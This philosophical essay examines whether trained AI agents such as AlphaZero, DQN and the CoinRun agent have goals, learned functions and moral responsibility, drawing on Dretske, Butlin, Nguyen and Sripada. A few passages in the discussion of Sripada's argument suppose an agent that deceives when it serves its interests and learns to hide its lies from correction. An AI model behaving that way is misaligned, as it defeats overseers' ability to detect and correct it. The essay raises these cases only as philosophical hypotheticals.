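Self-maintenance alone doesn't give something norms, so the account also needs to require regulation, as Barandiaran and colleagues do. Otherwise it would include a candle flame, whose heat helps keep it going by melting the wax and drawing fuel up the wick. The flame uses up its fuel, but that is a weak reason to exclude it, since bacteria in a sealed flask of sugar water do the same. The better reason is that the flame can't regulate itself. Some bacteria form tough spores when food runs short, whereas a flame can't burn lower to save wax.

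The can-collecting robot from the textbook regulates itself by recharging, and it gets a reward of −3 if its battery runs out. But a flat battery doesn't damage the robot. Someone can carry it to the charger a week later and it will work as before, whereas nobody can revive a bacterium whose membrane has dissolved. On the self-maintenance account, the −3 therefore gives the robot a reason to recharge only in the sense that its designers don't want to rescue it.

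If Dennett's robot could also repair itself and make its own spare parts, it would have to keep working to avoid falling apart, as an organism does. On the self-maintenance account, some events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, even though its owner had built it and set its standard of success. By contrast, a program that wrote its own reward function but did nothing to maintain itself would have no stake in anything. If the account is correct, whether an agent has a stake doesn't depend on who specified its reward, so the fourth premise is false on the stake reading too. The conclusion may still be true of AlphaZero, but for a different reason.

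A sterile worker bee is a different kind of problem for the account. She maintains herself, but normally has no offspring, and if she stings a mammal to defend the hive, she usually dies. Hamidi and Deacon describe the minimal feature of agency as "self-persistence through replication", which the worker doesn't achieve by herself. If the colony is the real agent, since it survives and reproduces with the help of her sting, then the bee looks like a tool with a borrowed norm, much like the robot that guards the sleeper. It would be strange to call her skill at finding flowers derivative for that reason. Millikan's approach fits the bee better, because it considers only what selection favoured stinging for, and stinging protected the hive.

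The hardest case for the view that all norms come from staying alive is a person who dies for a cause, such as a prisoner who refuses food until the government changes a law. On that view, he seems to be failing by his own standard, but most people would say that his standard is the cause and that he fails only if he gives in. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that psychological and cultural forms of life also sustain themselves. The prisoner may be preserving his identity as someone who doesn't give in, even if his body dies.

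This reply is plausible, but it makes machines harder to exclude. A habit can sustain itself because each performance makes the next more likely. During training, AlphaZero's way of playing also affects which games it plays, and those games strengthen or weaken that way of playing. If a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is enough for a norm, AlphaZero may have one while it is learning. Otherwise, supporters of the account have to say what more the prisoner has, and they can't appeal to his body, because he is destroying it.

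### Staying alive and playing Go

Even when a human plays Go, a move is good because it helps to win under the rules, not because it helps the player survive. A professional who depends on Go for her income might earn more by taking a bribe to lose. Her deliberate blunder would then help to feed her, but it would still be a bad move. The standard comes from the rules, which other people fixed long before she was born.

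A defender of the self-maintenance account can say that survival matters less directly. On this view, Go matters to the player because she is a living creature and things matter to living creatures, so nobody has to derive each good move from a need for food. This is much more reasonable, and it fits with how Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that a person takes over from her society. They say that she must adopt the norm, act on it and succeed or fail by it, and that her success or failure has some effect on her.

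But this explains why she cares about winning, not why she is good at it. If she became depressed and stopped caring whether she won, she could keep playing because her club expected her to, and get the same results. She would still have her skill without having a stake in the game. A defender could reply that she practised because she once cared. That may well be true, but it concerns how she acquired the skill. One can therefore accept that AlphaZero has no stake in winning without thinking less of its play.

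### Frames of reference

All these verdicts assume that there is a fact about whether a system has goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that there is such a fact only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that somebody has to make before judging the system. They adopt the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but count adaptivity separately from having goals, which gives four conditions, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

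| Condition | What somebody has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary | What belongs to the system | A person holding a stick may or may not include the stick |
| Being the source of its actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | One model of a system may contain an agent where another does not |
| Having a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
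| Adapting | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but always the same way to the same input |

To support the claim about goals, Abel and colleagues cite the result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Even a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as Dennett's proposal to treat something as having goals when doing so helps us understand it. Abel and colleagues regard their case as purely philosophical. They don't prove it formally or define a reference frame precisely, and they leave open how to choose a good one.

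They show convincingly that people make such choices, but their word "arbitrary" may go too far. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but two cars that crash do so in every frame. Similarly, a bacterium's membrane will break down if its metabolism stops, wherever we draw the boundary of the system. And we learn nothing new about a broken thermostat by saying that it has the goal of setting 20°, but if we say that a working one has the goal of keeping a room at 20°, we can predict that it will turn on the heating when somebody opens a window.

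Abel and colleagues could answer that calling the breakdown of the membrane a *failure* still takes a choice, the same doubt that arose about the autogen. If they are right, the critic can't treat it as a plain fact that people have goals of their own and AlphaZero doesn't, nor can AlphaZero's defenders treat the opposite as one. AlphaZero has no goals in a frame where only self-repairing systems have them, but it has the goal of winning in a frame where a system has whatever goals help us to predict it. In that second frame, the working thermostat has a goal too.

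## Learning as a source of functions and goals

A bacterium that swims away from sugar does badly by a standard set by its own need to stay alive. AlphaZero has no such need, so any standard of its own must have another source. Some philosophers think a history of learning can be that source. On their view, learning gives a system's internal states functions, which those states can perform well or badly, and may also give the whole system goals. This is the strongest positive case against the fourth premise, because an agent could have such functions and goals even if other people wrote its reward function.

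### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to explain thought without presupposing it. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes his comparison between explaining a mind and writing a recipe. A recipe that lists candy as an ingredient doesn't explain what candy is. Dretske held that a recipe for thought likewise can't include anyone's interpretations, "not even the attitudes and stances of others". According to the notes, he accepted Searle's conclusion that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and asked what else is needed.

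A large part of his answer was learning, which Butlin illustrates with a bird. The bird pecks at a red pellet while exploring and finds that it tastes good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and the reward strengthens the connection between this state and pecking. For Dretske, the bird's pecking then counts as an action because it meets three conditions:

1. An internal state of the bird correlates with a feature of its surroundings, in this case red pellets.
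2. The bird learns to behave in a certain way, by pecking, when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

The third condition matters most. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would have brought food no more often in that state than in any other, and the connection would not have formed. So the correlation with red pellets helps to explain why the state now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that the state represents red pellets, and even that a bird in this state believes red pellets are there. If a red bead later triggers the state, the bird has made a mistake, whether or not anyone is watching. Tree rings also correlate with rainfall, but they don't represent it in this way, because no tree has learned to do anything as a result of that correlation.

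Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change, but few people would call the change an action. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. A thermostat turns on the heating because an engineer knew how its sensor responds to cold, whereas the bird's connection formed through the bird's own experience.

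### Whether an artefact can be intelligent

Dretske's conditions seem to fit reinforcement learning very well, but in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) denied that genuine artificial intelligence was possible. According to Butlin, Dretske argued that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that nothing artificial can be one. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks in an earlier book.

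The argument is reasonable for a thermostat or a hand-written chess program, whose engineers made the connections themselves. It is much harder to apply to DQN, because its engineers built a learner, and the feedback it received while playing shaped the connections that choose its moves. Similarly, nobody would call a child's English artificial because she was conceived in a laboratory.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same journal, suggests that even ready-made connections could come to carry content. It distinguishes acquiring a new representational state from having an existing state become representational. Engineers could therefore load a machine with states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to once the machine interacts with its surroundings.

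Suppose an engineer gives a robot a connection between a detector for red pellets and a gripping movement. At first, the connection is there only because the engineer put it there. If gripping red pellets keeps earning reward, and the robot would otherwise have lost the connection, then the detector's correlation with red pellets gradually becomes part of the reason the connection is still there. The connection's status can change without any physical change, just as a banknote printed before its date of issue later becomes money. It isn't clear how much experience the robot would need. The proposal also requires a robot that is still learning, because if learning had stopped, the connection would have survived whether it worked or not.

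### Functions from feedback

The theory of *selected-effects functions*, which Butlin describes as a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, is about what a feature is for, whereas Dretske's account is about what a state represents. If a feature exists because selection favoured something it did, doing that is its function. The theory allows for malfunction, since a heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping.

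As Butlin reports, Nicholas Shea names particular processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for one formula. Shea includes learning because, like selection, it produces complex systems that bring about results reliably across varied conditions, often by using representations. His approach avoids a problem with the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 proposal, which was roughly that anything that persists because of its effects has a function. In a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea's account excludes the leak because it is not a complex system of the kind that selection and learning produce.

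Butlin extends the idea to machines. Training preserves or changes the connections in a network according to the feedback its outputs bring, much as natural selection preserves or removes traits according to how many offspring they lead to. For example, DQN might develop a pattern of activity that responds to the falling ball in Breakout by moving the paddle underneath it. If training kept this arrangement because it earned points, the pattern has the function of helping to return the ball, and it malfunctions if a flicker on the screen sets it off.

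The probes of AlphaZero's network found correlations, which can't show whether a pattern has the function of tracking king safety. That depends on why training kept the pattern, which researchers could investigate by studying copies of the network saved during training.

The CoinRun agent is harder to reconcile with the idea that learning frees an agent from its reward function. Moving right persisted in training because it led to the coin, the only source of reward. It also took the agent to the right-hand wall, but reaching the wall had no effect on the updates. On the selected-effects theory, the function of moving right was therefore to obtain the coin's reward, and an agent that runs past a moved coin fails by a standard that comes from its own history. Because the theory ties learned functions to the feedback that selected them, it supports part of the critic's second premise even as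 it undermines the fourth.

### When a learner has goals

Having a function isn't enough to make something an agent. A heart has a function but pursues nothing, and Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet, the image classifier. AlexNet still meets Dretske's conditions. Training links a pattern of activity to the label "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, just as the bird's experience links a visual state to pecking.

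Butlin therefore adds a requirement. On his *instrumental view*, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It responds to different inputs with different outputs, and learning is part of the process that led it to do so.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, which functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes.

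DQN meets both conditions, since it can learn to give up reward now for more later. AlexNet's label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and its learning rule would not account for any such effect.

Butlin tests the view on several other systems:

| System | Did it learn? | Was the learning sensitive to later consequences? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
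| DQN with its updates switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| System for bandit problems | Yes | No | Not generally |
| Robot programmed to cross one particular maze | No | No learning took place | No |
| Network trained to copy an agent's moves | Yes | No | No |

A *multi-armed bandit problem* is like choosing among slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The system has to learn which machine pays best, but it faces the same machines after each pull, so no choice can put it in a better position. The situation of Dretske's bird seems similar, since the bird makes one choice, to peck, and gets one reward. The bird presumably still qualifies because the same kind of learning can teach it longer sequences of actions, such as flying to a branch from which it can spot more pellets.

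Whether a frozen DQN is an agent depends on how agency is defined. If agents are things with the capacity to learn instrumentally, an untrained DQN is already an agent, and it stops being one when its engineers turn off the updates. Butlin sees some attraction in this view but prefers to start from actions, which he defines as outputs with the right kind of cause. On his approach, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after the learning ends.

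Butlin's verdict on a copy of DQN is the hardest to accept. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a second network to choose whatever a trained DQN would choose on every screen. The two networks play identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent. The copy was trained by comparing each of its outputs with DQN's choice. The consequences of the moves explain the copy's play only indirectly, by explaining why DQN made the choices in the training data.

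One could object that a network made by copying DQN's file of connection strengths hasn't faced consequences either, yet it would be odd to deny that the copy is an agent if the frozen original is one. Butlin could reply that the file preserves the structure that feedback shaped, whereas supervised training builds a new structure that happens to do the same thing. Similarly, a child's heart is for pumping because it descends from hearts that pumped, while a mechanical pump that does the same job has its function for a different reason.

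Language models trained only to predict text fail the test for the same reason as the copy. When such a model writes an essay, each word becomes part of its next input, but it could not have learned to exploit this, because its outputs did not affect its inputs during training. The models that Shao and colleagues rewarded for correct answers did train on long sequences of their own words, so they appear to meet Butlin's conditions.

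Having a goal in this sense doesn't require much. Butlin doesn't claim that DQN thinks about its goal, and his account doesn't imply that DQN cares how the game turns out. In slides for a later talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin treats it as a separate problem to explain what a system would need to have experiences that feel good or bad.

### Acting for reasons

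DQN does very little reasoning when it chooses a move. Other agents learn a model of their environment and use it to predict the results of their actions. Butlin's example is R-Max, which keeps one table of the predicted situations each action will lead to and another of the predicted rewards in each situation. Before acting, it calculates the total predicted reward for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then begins the sequence with the highest total.

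Suppose a robot stands in a hall. The room on the left contains a reward of 1, and an empty corridor on the right leads to a room with a reward of 5. The robot would go left if it looked only one step ahead, but it looks two steps ahead and goes right. One day it finds the far room empty. Back in the hall, a robot that keeps its tables up to date compares 1 with 0 and goes left. A robot that learns like DQN, by updating only the action it has just taken, has lowered its estimate only for the last step, from the corridor into the room. It will go right at least once more before it lowers its estimate for going right from the hall.

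The first robot's current expectations explain its current behavior. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents that search forward through a model in this way can do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* draws a related distinction between actions that occur because they are reasonable and actions done for reasons. DQN's moves seem to be of the first kind, since training kept them because they worked. AlphaZero's search compares possible continuations before each move, so it looks more like the robot with the tables. Programmers supplied its model, the rules of chess, and Butlin doesn't count a system as an agent if it only plans with a supplied model. But AlphaZero also learned the evaluations that guide its planning.

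Many philosophers would require more than this. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong describes Elizabeth Anscombe's test, by which an action is intentional only if the agent can answer "Why?" from its own point of view. Neither AlphaZero nor a dog digging up a bone can do this, but Wong notes that philosophers have increasingly criticized judging all agency by the standards of healthy human adults. Butlin's claim is plausible if the standard is one that a dog can meet.

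### What value estimates represent

An agent that acts on its expectations must in some sense represent what it expects. Radical enactivists want to explain action without internal representations, and they hold that even a person catching a swirling leaf doesn't need to represent it. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reply in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that these critics have the wrong kind of representation in mind. Philosophers long took their examples from 1950s experiments on cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving dots. If such a "fly detector" represents anything, it represents something that is present and triggers it.

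Rusanen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning agents have a different kind of representation, one directed at goals. A value estimate represents the reward to expect, and a forward model, such as R-Max's table of expected situations, represents what an action would lead to. No object in front of the agent triggers these states, because they concern things that haven't happened and may never. Rusanen and colleagues judge them by whether they help the agent maximise reward, not by whether they describe the world correctly.

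That contrast is a little too sharp for value estimates, which can also be accurate or inaccurate. In the three-state chain, the agent's estimate for B after two episodes was 0.225 when the true value was 0.9. The estimate was wrong about the reward to come, whether or not anyone interpreted it. But inaccurate estimates can still be useful for choosing between moves. An agent that values two moves at 0.2 and 0.3 makes the same choice as one that values them correctly at 0.8 and 0.9.

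Value estimates are therefore among the best candidates for states that are about something, and the content reading denies that these agents have such states. The critic can point out that the reward function determines what makes value estimates accurate. Rusanen and colleagues call that function "external" to the agent in a technical sense, but they apply the same idea to animals. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey and not for a cat, and neither is mistaken about it.

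They also warn against confusing a computer model's environment with the physical world. A simulated hand's forward model represents the next state of the simulation, not of a real hand and leaf. The distinction matters a great deal for robots but much less for AlphaZero, because the positions in its search are actual chess positions.

### Where the learning process gets its function

Butlin's second condition requires the learning process itself to have the function of promoting a certain form of feedback. He notes that every real form of learning comes from natural selection or design, and that "forms of learning themselves have functions". He thinks this should make us more confident that learning gives rise to standards.

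A critic can use this to make the main objection to Dretske's view. DQN's learning rule has the function of increasing reward because engineers built it for that. If the pattern that tracks the ball gets its function from the learning rule, and the rule gets its function from the engineers, then the pattern's function seems to derive from other people's purposes, like the vending machine's. If so, Dretske's recipe would include as an ingredient what it is supposed to make.

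But the bird's capacity to learn also originated outside it. Selection favoured ancestors that repeated what tasted good, because tasty things were usually nourishing. It did not favour recognising these red pellets, which an experimenter may have dyed the day before. The general function of the bird's learning therefore comes from selection on its ancestors, while the particular function of its pellet-detecting state comes from its own experience. Similarly, DQN's engineers gave its learning rule a general function, and feedback from Breakout gave a particular pattern the function of tracking the ball.

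The critic may answer that engineers have purposes and natural selection has none. The engineers' purposes help to cause what DQN learns, but the feedback it actually receives determines the functions of its states. If a programmer typed a minus sign by mistake, so that DQN received reward for losing the ball, it would learn to lose. A pattern that responds to the falling ball would then acquire the function of moving the paddle out of the way, even though everybody involved wanted the opposite. The vending machine is different, because its standard changes whenever its owners' purposes do.

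The critic could still say, correctly, that the programmer intended the rule to maximise the number, whatever the number measured. But the process may not need a prior function at all. Suppose a mutation allows a chick to learn from reward in a way that none of its ancestors could. Selection hasn't yet favoured this ability, so on the selected-effects theory it has no function. Taken literally, Butlin's second condition would imply that the chick doesn't act when it uses the ability to get food, although its distant descendants might act by doing the same thing. This is hard to believe. It seems better to require only that the process responds to instrumental value, and to treat its function as supporting evidence. Shea's approach would still exclude the gas leak, because a leak doesn't learn from feedback.

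So a learned function can be traced back to the designers, but its content is not borrowed from them. Wong similarly argues that artificial agents can act even if their agency is in some sense parasitic on human agency. Learning does not, however, remove the designers' control over what counts as reward. Everything DQN learned, it learned by trying to increase a clipped score that other people chose.

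### A duplicate with no past

If functions and goals depend on history, something without a history can't have them. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes a famous problem for this idea. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the matter there forms an exact physical duplicate of a normal human, who laughs if someone tickles him. Many people feel sure that he has thoughts, but according to theories like Dretske's and Millikan's he has none, because he has never learned anything and has no ancestors.

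There could also be a swamp version of DQN. A computer fills a network with random numbers, and by coincidence they exactly match a trained DQN's connection values. This network plays Breakout as well as the original. It differs from an ordinary copy, which has those values because the original learned them.

Someone who thinks that history matters has to accept that the lucky network has no goals and that none of its states has the function of tracking the ball. They must also accept that the swampman's heart isn't for pumping and that he isn't acting when he reaches for a glass of water. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not immediately be an agent, but the swampman could become one by learning, much as the robot's ready-made connection could acquire content. Someone who thinks that history matters can still call the lucky network competent, since it would reliably do well at Breakout.

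Other philosophers define agency by what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes its essential property to be the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A duplicate of R-Max would have this ability as soon as it existed. DQN's status is less clear, because it estimates how much reward each action would bring without predicting what would happen. This approach makes a system's origins irrelevant, so its supporters could exclude the network trained to copy DQN's moves only by finding a difference in how it works now. Wong leaves open whether an exact duplicate of a system's architecture would have the same functions.

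The critic who relies on the content reading faces a dilemma, because AlphaZero's history also includes people writing its reward function. If history doesn't matter, AlphaZero's states have as much content as those of a chance duplicate that had no designers, so its designers can't make that content derivative. If history does matter, the critic has to consider all of it, including the millions of games in which feedback shaped the network. The critic would need a further argument to show that design counts and learning doesn't. That argument can't just be that the learning process came from outside the agent, because the bird's did too.

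## Skill in pursuing ends set by others

Even if learning gives DQN's internal states functions of their own, people chose the score it learned to increase. On the standard reading, this alone makes its competence derivative. Other people also set the hired coach's goal, but the critic answered that she had aims of her own, while an agent like AlphaZero gets all its standards from outside. Games are a good test of this answer because human players also get their goals from rules that other people wrote.

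### Goals from a rule book

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) contrasts playing with work, in which people look for the most efficient way to get what they want. Someone who only wanted a golf ball in a hole would put it there by hand, but a golfer hits it with a stick from several hundred yards away. According to Suits, players try to bring about a particular state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow. These are fewer than would otherwise be available, and players accept the restriction only because it makes the activity possible.

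Suits distinguishes three ends in a game. In chess, the first is to get the pieces into a position where the opponent's king can't escape, which a cheat can do by moving a knight along a diagonal. The second is to win, which means reaching that position by legal moves. The third is to play, which means trying to win. A human player takes the first two ends from the rule book, but we still credit her skill to her and not to the people who wrote the rules.

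AlphaZero cannot cheat because its search considers only legal moves, so it has never accepted a restriction in order to play. By Suits's definition, it arguably doesn't play games at all. Human players differ in that they choose to follow the rules, but they face the same problem of finding a good move among the legal ones.

Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, describes friends opening a new board game. They sort the cardboard tokens into piles without caring about any of them, then read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. For the next few hours, a shortage of green tokens can make them anxious. Afterwards they sweep all the tokens into a bag. Nguyen cites the game designer Reiner Knizia, who considers the scoring system his most important tool because it creates the players' motivation. A scoring system therefore gives players a goal, roughly as a reward function does for a learning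 agent.

Nguyen also distinguishes the goal of a game from a player's *purpose* in playing it. He and his wife took up racquetball to keep fit. During a match he tries as hard as he can to win, but he would turn down free lessons, because he would beat her too easily and they would both stop enjoying it. He calls this *striving play*, in which the player takes on the goal for the sake of the struggle. In *achievement play*, the player wants the win itself or something it brings, such as prize money.

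A striving player has to put their purpose in playing out of mind for a while. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept slipping him money so that the game wouldn't end. The boy was having fun, but he had missed something about how to play.

The critic can say that AlphaZero may have the goal of winning but has no purpose in playing. However, a purpose explains why someone plays and when she stops, and two people can play equally well when one plays for fun and the other for money. Achieving a purpose does sometimes take a further ability, though. Nguyen imagines someone winning at charades so aggressively that everyone else is miserable. A player who notices this and eases off has an ability that AlphaZero lacks, but lacking it doesn't make AlphaZero worse at chess.

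### Ends that are hard to drop

The critic may reply that a person can take up the goal of a game and later drop it. In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen himself treats this ability to take on ends temporarily as distinctively human. Camp replies that such ends are also common outside games, since people take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company.

Suppose a clinic hires a surgeon to reshape noses. The clinic and its patients decide what a good result is, and she privately thinks most of the noses were fine before. She can resign whenever she likes. If she signed a contract that bound her to the clinic for five years, she would lose that freedom, but signing wouldn't itself make her operations any worse.

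A conscript has even less choice, since the army teaches him to shoot for a war he opposes and he will go to prison if he leaves. If he hits the target reliably, he is still a good shot. The critic can point out that, unlike AlphaZero, he has standards of his own, by which he condemns the war, and that he could miss on purpose.

Suits's golfer George is a closer match. George is so devoted to golf that his wife and six children are destitute, and he doesn't see this as a reason to play less. Suits also imagines a racing driver who runs over a child because swerving off the track would disqualify him. Suits agrees that both men are repugnant but insists that they are playing games, because it would be odd if complete dedication to an activity meant that one wasn't really doing it. Even if George lost the ability to want anything except a low score, he would be no worse at golf.

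So even if the critic limits the fourth premise to agents that get all their standards from outside, the premise gives no reason to think less of their skill. George has lost authority over his ends, which is the ability to judge and change what he pursues. A beginner who chooses to take up chess has this authority but little skill at the game. It may be that nobody has much of this authority, which would be more troubling.

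### Sripada's argument about responsibility

In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that reinforcement learning agents are never truly responsible for what they do. He considers an agent morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it.

He asks us to imagine an agent that gets reward for cheese and not for grapes. It might pick an action that leads to grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the action leads. But if it acts *knowingly*, which Sripada defines as having an accurate value function, and *competently*, which he defines as making no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. The same holds for an agent whose reward function favours bad outcomes over good ones. His argument can be set out in five steps:

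1. Designers or biology fix a reinforcement learning agent's reward function before it learns anything.
2. An agent that acts knowingly and competently chooses whatever best serves its reward function.
3. An agent with a bad reward function therefore can't knowingly and competently do good instead.
4. The agent can't change its reward function by learning from reward, because the reward function decides what counts as an improvement.
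5. An agent that can't knowingly and competently do good, and can't learn its way out of this, is not responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada supports the last step by appealing to intuition. He thinks his argument improves on two well-known arguments against moral responsibility. Peter van Inwagen argues that if the distant past and the laws of nature together determine what we do, we aren't responsible for it, because we control neither. Galen Strawson argues that to be responsible for an action, a person must also be responsible for the desires and principles behind it. Sripada instead traces the lack of responsibility to one identifiable part of the agent. His argument doesn't depend on whether the laws of nature determine everything, and it doesn't require anyone to be responsible for their own desires.

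Intuitions about the last step probably vary with the example. Some people are so kind that they could never knowingly torture an animal, and they still seem to deserve praise even though what they care about makes them unable to do otherwise. Sripada's examples concern bad actions, but his conclusion also covers good ones, so he needs to explain why this kind of inability excuses a cruel agent without taking away a kind agent's credit, or accept that it does both.

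### Attempts to free the agent

Sripada considers several changes that might make the agent responsible, such as putting it in a much larger world. He accepts that a complex reinforcement learning agent can deliberate, plan and exercise self-control, but it does all of this in service of the same reward function.

Adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose at each choice an agent takes the action its learning recommends with probability 0.9 and the alternative with probability 0.1. If its reward function is bad, it will then do some good about one time in ten. Sripada answers that the randomness only makes the agent less predictable. We wouldn't praise it for good it did by accident.

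An agent might also learn its reward function, but this, like Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function, requires a measure of what is best. Sripada calls this measure a higher-order reward function and says it limits which rewards the agent can arrive at. One could add another level to choose the measure, but the highest level would still be fixed.

A more sophisticated proposal is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. The agent might begin with the principle that it may deceive others when this serves its own interests. It could then ask, as Immanuel Kant recommended, whether it could rationally want everybody to follow this principle, and give it up if the answer is no. Sripada replies that the agent could equally have been rewarded for doing whatever its selfish interests require. An agent with this "devilish" target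 could reach the same conclusion about deception by the same moral reasoning, yet have no motive to act on it.

The last proposal compares rewards with the starting beliefs of a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either three times in four or once in four. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that it favours heads, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. Each head triples the odds that it does, and each tail cuts them to a third. After six more heads than tails, the odds are 729 times higher, which puts Anna at 98.8% and Ben at 99.98%, so their starting beliefs hardly matter any more. Perhaps an agent with enough experience would likewise end up with the right aims, whatever rewards it started with.

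Sripada thinks this comparison matches the wrong parts:

| | What stays fixed | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward function | Value estimates and policy |
| Bayesian learning | The measure of accuracy | Probabilities |

The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Evidence changes Anna's probabilities but not whether a lower score is better. If she wanted a high score, more evidence would help her be more wrong. Likewise, the values in the three-state chain from the first section would have ended up the same if they had started at 5 instead of 0, but not if the final reward had been different.

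These replies make a good case that a learning process can't choose its own standard of success, but they don't show that a whole person has only one. If a brain contains several learning processes with different aims, someone might use one of them to correct another, and it isn't obvious that any single reward function would then limit what she could knowingly do. Sripada has argued elsewhere that value serves as a common currency in human decisions, and his argument about people seems to depend on a similar claim.

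### Attachments and people

Sripada qualifies the claim that a reward function is fixed in advance. Nobody is born caring about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, but a child may be born with a tendency to enjoy displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends. Watching games with them can attach him to the team, and from then on its results produce reward signals in his head. Sripada says that in such cases "prespecified reward function" is short for the inborn basis that guides these attachments.

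This is a bigger concession than it may seem. A boy who craves company and excitement might become attached to a street gang or to a lifeboat crew, depending on where he grows up. So biology hasn't given him a bad reward function, and if he joined the gang, he could later find company and excitement in the lifeboat crew and leave. Sripada can reply that the inborn basis still determines which attachments the boy can form, and that the boy chose neither the basis nor the town. But if the basis allows both lives, it can't stop him from knowingly choosing the better one.

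The qualification also affects the reply that people can drop their ends. The friends at the board game lose interest in green tokens at once, but they don't stop wanting to have fun together as easily. Nguyen says our basic values are hard to change, and that he could give up caring about art or philosophy only with significant time and effort. People can change many more of their ends than AlphaZero can, but if Sripada is right, they do so for the sake of other ends that they can't change.

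Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learning agents, and lists philosophers and cognitive scientists who have defended models of this kind. He concludes that if we are such agents, we aren't truly responsible for what we do either.

### What the argument takes for granted

Sripada's argument requires an agent that does bad things knowingly and competently. If having a reward function written by others meant that an agent was not really competent, there would be no such agent to excuse. Anyone who uses his argument against machines therefore accepts that machines can be skilled, and denies only that they are responsible for how they use their skill.

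The critic's argument doesn't transfer responsibility to the engineers either. If people are reinforcement learning agents too, engineers who wrote a bad reward function were pursuing their own rewards, so by the same argument they aren't responsible for writing it. The critic would need another reason to give them moral credit or blame.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, following Ryle, describe a weaker form of responsibility, which skilled people take for their own performance. A good driver recognises ice as a reason to slow down, and can say so if asked. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether future reinforcement learning agents could respond to reasons in this way. They don't think it would be enough for moral responsibility, which on many views also requires responding to moral reasons. On such views, it matters less where an agent's aims came from. Sripada's "devilish" agent would not meet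 this requirement if moral reasons never move it, but an agent whose aim is to do what morality requires might meet it, even though other people gave it that aim.

The purpose of blame also matters. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suggest that if blame is meant to improve behaviour, it could work on a learning agent as corrective feedback. Others think that wrongdoers ought to suffer or feel the harm they have done, which an agent that feels nothing couldn't do. Correction might also work for the wrong reason, since a selfish agent that loses reward whenever it gets caught lying will learn to lie less or to hide its lies better.

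### If the agent's goal is not its reward

Sripada assumes that an agent's reward function determines what it seeks for its own sake, but this isn't true of every trained agent. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, but it learned to head for the right-hand end of the level. Sripada can say that this agent didn't act knowingly, because its value function was wrong about levels where the coin had moved. On his definition, running past the coin is like choosing grapes out of ignorance.

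This answer is weaker if the agent knows more. Suppose a company trains a sales agent with a reward for every sale, in a market where honest answers bring the most sales, and the agent comes to aim at honesty. The company then moves it to a market where lies bring more sales. The agent correctly predicts that a lie would bring in more reward, and tells the truth anyway. Sripada would have to call this a mistake, but the agent knows what it is doing and does it well. If such an agent is possible, the second step of his argument is false, and a reward function that favours bad outcomes doesn't always prevent an agent from knowingly doing good.

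It doesn't follow that the agent is responsible for its honesty, since it didn't choose to aim at honesty, and training in a different market might have made it a liar. But this is no longer Sripada's argument, because more training could change a learned goal, so the goal isn't fixed in the way he says a reward function is. To deny that the agent is responsible, he would have to say that nobody is responsible for acting on a goal unless they are also responsible for having it. That is close to the principle of Strawson's that he wanted to avoid relying on.

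De Font-Reaulx, who spoke at UMass Amherst's first symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, as did Sripada, proposes that rewards are evidence about value. Under this proposal, an agent could ignore a reward that it judged misleading. But the agent doesn't choose the hidden quantity that its rewards are evidence of, so Sripada could accept the proposal and make the same argument about that quantity.

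### What would give an agent moral status

An agent that isn't responsible for anything might still deserve consideration. Dung says in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that a being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, and that this is logically independent of the ability to act for moral reasons. A newborn baby has moral status although she can do very little and nobody would blame her for anything.

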